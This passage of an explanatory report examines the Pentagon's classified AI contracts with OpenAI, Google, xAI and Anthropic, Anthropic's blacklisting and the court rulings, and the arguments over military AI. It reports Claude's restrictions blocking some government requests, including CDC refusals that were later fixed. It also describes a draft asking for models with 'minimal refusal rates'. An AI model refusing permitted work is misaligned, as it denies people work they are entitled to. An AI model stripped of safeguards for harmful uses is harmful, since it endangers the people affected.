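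According to the files, all four companies agreed not just to sell software but also to comment on the Pentagon's AI strategy, join simulated exercises and forecast risks from their own future models. In return, they could receive briefings on military missions and threats. Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected that companies have a conflict of interest when they report on the dangers of their own products. She wanted independent assessments instead.

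The February 27 version of OpenAI's contract provides for company engineers to help government staff install and use the system. The Pentagon can send them to "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands, the headquarters that direct US military operations around the world. OpenAI presents its cleared engineers as a safeguard, and they may well notice misuse because they work beside the users. But their job under this clause is to make the system useful to the military, not to police its use.

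In the same version, the government blacked out all the text of a section headed "System Oversight". The section could give OpenAI strong powers to inspect how the Pentagon uses the models, or very weak ones. Biddle noted that the released xAI and Google documents contain no such section. However, the government had not yet handed over those companies' contracts for classified networks, so the comparison is weak evidence about whether OpenAI won better terms.

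The most contested passage concerns refusal rates, the share of requests a model declines. A contract document labelled P00003 lists work on "OpenAI Mission Models", which it defines as national-security models with "minimal refusal rates". The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reported that a separate document, which both sides signed on February 6, showed OpenAI agreeing to a version labelled P00003.

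The Intercept had asked the government for final contracts only, and none of the files was marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon first confirmed that P00003 was the signed version. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation and said the Pentagon needed more time. Days after that, the lawyer said the document was not the final version and promised to send the correct one, but gave no date.

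OpenAI says it never agreed to the wording. Evans said the document appears to be an early Pentagon draft, and that OpenAI rejected the phrase and had it removed. A Pentagon spokesperson said the phrase does not appear in any active contract with the company.

Their account is plausible, since a draft and a final version can carry the same number, but the government's change of story is a good reason to want the executed text. The February 27 contract has a section with the same heading about "Mission Models", but the government redacted everything under it. At the least, the document suggests that the Pentagon wanted a model that seldom refused, which is hard to reconcile with Mulligan's account that the customer was happy for OpenAI to refuse whatever it liked.

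Khlaaf thought the phrase probably meant a model with few or no safeguards. It could also mean a model that no longer rejects harmless questions because they mention explosives, which an army could reasonably want. But if OpenAI had accepted the phrase, the Pentagon could have called any refusal a failure to deliver, and the safety stack would have lost much of its value as an independent check.

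### Staff and public reaction

Altman admitted that the deal was "definitely rushed" and that its announcement looked "opportunistic and sloppy". In the following days, people uninstalled ChatGPT at a rate nearly 300 percent above normal, and Anthropic's Claude replaced it for a time as the most downloaded app in the United States, according to Glover. The percentage measures the increase in uninstalls, not how many customers OpenAI lost.

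Opposition continued after the March 2 wording. On March 6, protesters displayed "killer robots" in front of the Capitol in Washington. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's work on robotics and consumer hardware, resigned the next day. She said she respected Altman and the team, but that surveillance of Americans without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorization were "lines that deserved more deliberation than they got".

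Shortly after signing the deal, OpenAI approached Sarah Yager, who has worked on human rights and the military for 30 years. She hesitated because she suspected the company might want her for its image. Younger employees who worried about what they were building helped persuade her, and in June she became OpenAI's first human rights and responsible deployment lead.

At a conference in New York on October 6, Yager said that what the military might do with AI in targeting "keeps me up at night", Forlini reported. Yager also said that she had brought in international experts to test the models with prompts about high-stakes military situations, and that engineers had adjusted the models in response, partly so that they would answer questions about the laws of war appropriately. If those changes reach the models on the classified networks, they could affect the advice an officer receives even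 when the contract permits the request.

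## What Google, Meta, Anthropic and xAI did, and the argument about rivals

Anthropic put its models to classified use for the Pentagon before OpenAI did, and Google later agreed to terms that look weaker than OpenAI's. Comparing the companies helps separate what OpenAI chose from what the Pentagon was demanding of all of them.

### Google drops its weapons pledge

In 2018, Google was working on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage for targeting. Thousands of employees signed a petition against it, several resigned, and Google let the contract lapse. It then pledged not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, traces how the company moved away from that position.

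Google removed the pledge in February 2025. Two of its executives, James Manyika and Demis Hassabis, wrote at the time that a global competition for AI leadership was under way, that democracies should lead, and that like-minded companies and governments should work together on AI that supports national security. By the standard applied to OpenAI, Google deserves more criticism for breaking a promise, because it had made a public commitment about what it would build, whereas OpenAI's ban was a rule for customers. But Google explained its reasons publicly, which OpenAI did not do when it deleted its ban.

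In April 2026, more than 560 Google employees published a letter asking chief executive Sundar Pichai to refuse classified work with the Pentagon. The next day, The Information reported that Google had already signed a deal allowing its AI to be used for "any lawful government purpose", according to The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon*. That report relied on one anonymous source and described a deal without restrictions. According to later reporting, the agreement says that Google's technology "is not intended for", and "should not be used for", domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Experts told Nolan that this wording does not bind the Pentagon.

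The agreement also covers safety filters. Charlie Bullock, a senior research fellow at LawAI, a legal research group, read the terms as requiring Google to remove technical safeguards that stop the government from doing something lawful. He found no such requirement in the published parts of OpenAI's contract, though he warned that other parts could undermine OpenAI's assurances. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, had spent two months trying to stop the deal and called its terms "shameful".

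About a thousand people eventually signed the letter, according to one DeepMind researcher, but Google told staff that it "proudly" works with the military. A former employee who had resigned over Maven said that Google had since closed its internal social network and many of its mailing lists, and that layoffs had weakened workers' bargaining power. The DeepMind researcher thought that OpenAI had drawn most of the public anger and that Google hoped people had moved on.

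### xAI and Meta

xAI also agreed to "all lawful use" on classified networks, and The Next Web found no apparent restrictions in its deal. Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon have accepted similar language, Nolan reported. The table compares the four AI developers whose models the Pentagon has used, or agreed to use, for classified work.

| Company | Permitted use | Stated limits | Control of safety filters |
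|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | All lawful purposes, with conditions | Clauses on surveillance, autonomous weapons and high-stakes decisions | OpenAI, by its own account |
| Google | Any lawful government purpose | Wording against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons that experts consider unenforceable | Google must reportedly adjust them on request |
| xAI | All lawful use | None apparent | Not public |
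| Anthropic, before the break | Uses allowed by its policy for defense customers | Bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare | Anthropic trained the model but could not block requests after delivery |

In November 2024, Meta made an exception to its ban on military use of Llama, its family of freely downloadable models, for US national-security agencies and their contractors. In May 2025, Meta and Anduril announced that they would build headsets for soldiers together. Meta has little means of enforcing any limit on Llama, because anyone who downloads it can alter it and run it on their own machines. Earlier in 2024, before Meta made the exception, researchers linked to China's army published a paper on a military chatbot they had built from an older Llama model, although Meta's rules forbade military use.

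### Anthropic's two limits

US intelligence and defense agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, when the company announced a partnership with Palantir, a data-analysis contractor, to supply them. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the relationship grew and then collapsed. The Pentagon vetted the company for 18 months, then cleared it to support Top Secret work. In July 2025, it awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

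Anthropic's policy for defense customers allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. News outlets have reported that the US military used Claude in strikes on Iran. Neither ban would have prohibited this unless Claude was directing attacks on its own.

In the autumn of 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing Claude's place on GenAI.mil, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept the two bans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He offered more than once to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

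Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, 2026. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply-chain risk, which would treat it as a danger to national security, or treat it as essential to national security by invoking the Defense Production Act, a law that can compel companies to supply the government.

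Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth forbade military contractors to do any business with the company. On March 3, Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that bars a supplier's products from Pentagon systems on security grounds.

Anthropic's written limits were stricter than the ones OpenAI accepted hours after the break, but Anthropic had little power to enforce them. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts or change or shut down a model after delivery. Apart from whatever Claude was trained to refuse, the bans depended on the Pentagon choosing to honor them. OpenAI says that it runs the filters and keeps its models on cloud servers. If that is accurate, OpenAI is better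 placed than Anthropic was to notice a forbidden use, but its contract gives it weaker grounds to object.

### Why two courts disagreed

Hegseth made two designations against Anthropic under separate laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down the designation made under section 3252 of Title 10. On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other (No. 26-1049), made under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Only that court may review designations under the Act. The Pentagon had called the two designations "distinct agency actions", according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026).

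The laws define the risk differently. Section 3252 concerns an "adversary" who may sabotage a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it. Lin concluded that this covers hidden attacks, and that a supplier does not become an adversary by openly insisting on contract terms. The 2018 act covers "any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a system so as to "deny" or disrupt its use. The majority in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) held that the Pentagon had ample support for finding such a risk, because Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude that stop it from doing certain tasks.

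The ruling depended largely on whether manipulation requires bad intent. The majority used a neutral dictionary definition, roughly to control something skilfully, and considered Anthropic's conduct rather than its motives. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, in dissent, thought Congress had meant "nefarious actors" who use deception. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, likewise objected that the majority had relied on a dictionary when Congress's own words indicated different threats. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) warned that the ruling treats open licensing terms like hostile acts. CCIA is a technology trade group that filed a brief for Anthropic, but Henderson made much the same point.

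The different statutes are only part of the explanation, because both courts also considered whether the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for its speech. Lin found that it had, citing an internal memo in which Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Amodei, complained of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". On March 4, the day after the designation, Michael wrote to Amodei that "we are very close here", which seems inconsistent with suspecting Anthropic of sabotage.

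The appeals court interpreted the same events differently. The majority noted that Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI since its founding, and that the Pentagon had nonetheless given it a contract and kept negotiating after Amodei published a long essay on the subject in January. The Pentagon acted only when he refused the contract term, according to the passage reproduced in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). This timeline explains well why the Pentagon stopped buying Claude, but it does little to explain why Hegseth also barred contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic. The government conceded that it had no statutory basis for that order, which was at issue only in the San Francisco case.

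The judges also read the evidence of risk differently. The D.C. Circuit wrote that Claude's restrictions had blocked government requests more than once, and that a dispute over an overseas operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform. Lin's account is milder. The refusals she discusses happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix them. In the military case, an Anthropic executive talking to a software vendor had questioned a use of Claude but did nothing to stop it. Amodei then assured the Pentagon that the company had no objection.

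The designation under the 2018 act remains in place. In September, the Pentagon expected to move all its classified AI work off Claude by October (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). On October 13, it asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse expected the court to agree to rehear the case because it has reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

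The decision also matters to OpenAI. Government lawyers argued in San Francisco that AI models are so "staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon can't evaluate them like hardware, Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* reported. They also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. If a restriction built into a model can count as a supply-chain risk whatever its purpose, so could OpenAI's filters, which might block a lawful request during an operation. The Pentagon has agreed to those filters for now, but OpenAI would negotiate any future disagreement knowing what happened to Anthropic.

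### Do democracies need these companies' models?

OpenAI and Google both defend military work by pointing to rivals. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Authoritarian states will use frontier AI for military purposes.
2. Democracies that lack it will be less able to defend themselves.
3. AI companies in democracies should therefore supply their armed forces.

The first premise is sound. China's 2019 defense white paper stated that intelligent warfare was on the horizon, and the chatbot built from Llama shows that army-linked researchers are trying out language models for military use. The urgency of the threat depends partly on the gap between American and Chinese models. A lead of a few months would leave the United States little time to test a system before its rivals had something comparable, while a lead of several years would make haste much harder to justify.

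The second premise is true of some uses and doubtful for others. Finding security flaws in software before an enemy does is useful, but an inaccurate AI-generated report that nearly leads a navy to target the wrong ship makes a country less safe.

Even if both premises hold, they don't establish what terms a company should accept. Anthropic supplied the Pentagon for well over a year with its two bans in force, and Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" while demanding that Anthropic drop them. A need for frontier AI is therefore a much stronger reason to sell to the Pentagon than to allow "all lawful purposes". To justify the wider permission, defenders must show that the banned uses are themselves necessary. They have a case on autonomous weapons, because an enemy that jams communications can cut off drones that wait for human approval. But it is hard to see how mass surveillance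 of Americans would help against China's army.

The argument also places a weaker duty on any single company than it seems to. OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon the day after Anthropic's public refusal, and Google did so later. The armed forces would have gone without frontier AI only if every capable supplier had refused, and none of the companies compared here proposed a collective refusal.

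### Who should decide what is allowed

Hegseth argued against Anthropic on grounds of authority, writing in his February 27 post that the president and the American people would determine the fate of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". The reasoning is that contractors should accept any lawful use because voters can remove the officials who answer for the use of force, and a contractor's limits let a private executive overrule those officials.

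Amodei agreed that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions". The disagreement is over whether a company overrules anyone by limiting how its technology is used.

The Pentagon's best evidence is Michael's court declaration about a meeting on December 4, 2025, where he said Anthropic's leaders told him the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to seek an exception to a red line. If his account is right, the proposal was a bad one, because no commander should have to call a supplier during an attack. Reuters reported that the appeals court was also troubled by the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly". However, an offer to consider exceptions gives the customer more freedom than a flat ban would, and Anthropic could not shut down a model it had already delivered.

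Declining to sell a product for one purpose is not a veto while the customer can buy it elsewhere, and Hegseth said that he could. If the few companies able to build frontier models all adopted the same limit, their refusal would come closer to a veto. A handful of executives would then be setting military policy, and the Pentagon's complaint would be much stronger.

Critics reply that the law lags behind the technology, so allowing any "lawful" use permits things no legislature has considered. The record supports them on surveillance, since the government can lawfully buy Americans' data from brokers and analyse it with AI. On autonomous weapons, the main limits come from a Pentagon directive that the Pentagon can rewrite, so a company that promises to allow any lawful use lets its customer set some of the restrictions.

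The argument from democracy is best read as an argument for Congress to legislate. Until Congress does, a company that refuses some uses takes no power away from voters, and Lin noted that the Pentagon can choose another vendor. Using a security law to punish the refusal is harder to defend on democratic grounds, because it makes suppliers afraid to raise objections that legislators might want to hear.

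### Competition among companies and among states

Critics often say that OpenAI's military work feeds an arms race. This can mean that AI companies are undercutting each other's limits or that the United States and China are arming faster.

There is good evidence for the claim about companies. Hegseth used the existence of other vendors to press Anthropic, and OpenAI's deal that week proved him right. Google could then argue that it was not the only company to accept the Pentagon's wording. OpenAI had asked the Pentagon to offer every company the terms it had won, but those terms did not become a minimum. Bullock told Nolan that Google's contract lacks even the guarantee against certain kinds of domestic mass surveillance that OpenAI's seems to contain. Some employees saw a common interest in resisting this pressure, and staff from OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, their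 competitor.

OpenAI's deal did not necessarily cause Google's, even though it came first. Hegseth had already demanded the same wording in every AI contract in his January memorandum, and Google had dropped its weapons pledge a year before that. The Pentagon would probably have pushed just as hard without OpenAI. But OpenAI made it easier for the Pentagon to punish Anthropic, because the Pentagon could cut off one leading lab without losing access to the others.

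The claim about states needs different evidence, showing that China builds or fields military AI faster because American companies sell to the Pentagon. The contracts and court records contain no such evidence, and China's interest in intelligent warfare predates all of these deals. American purchases could still speed China up, since new weapons have often prompted rivals to respond, but the terms of a software contract are a small part of what Chinese planners would consider. Meta's open release had a more direct effect because it gave Chinese military researchers an American model.

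Khlaaf raises a different objection, that the labs promote the arms-race story because it gives them a reason to seek government contracts and to treat caution as a danger. A company can profit from a real threat, so this motive does not make the story false, but it does make the labs' own statements poor evidence of how large the threat is. Her objection also counts against critics who accuse OpenAI of fuelling a race with China, because they assume the same race that the company cites in its defense.
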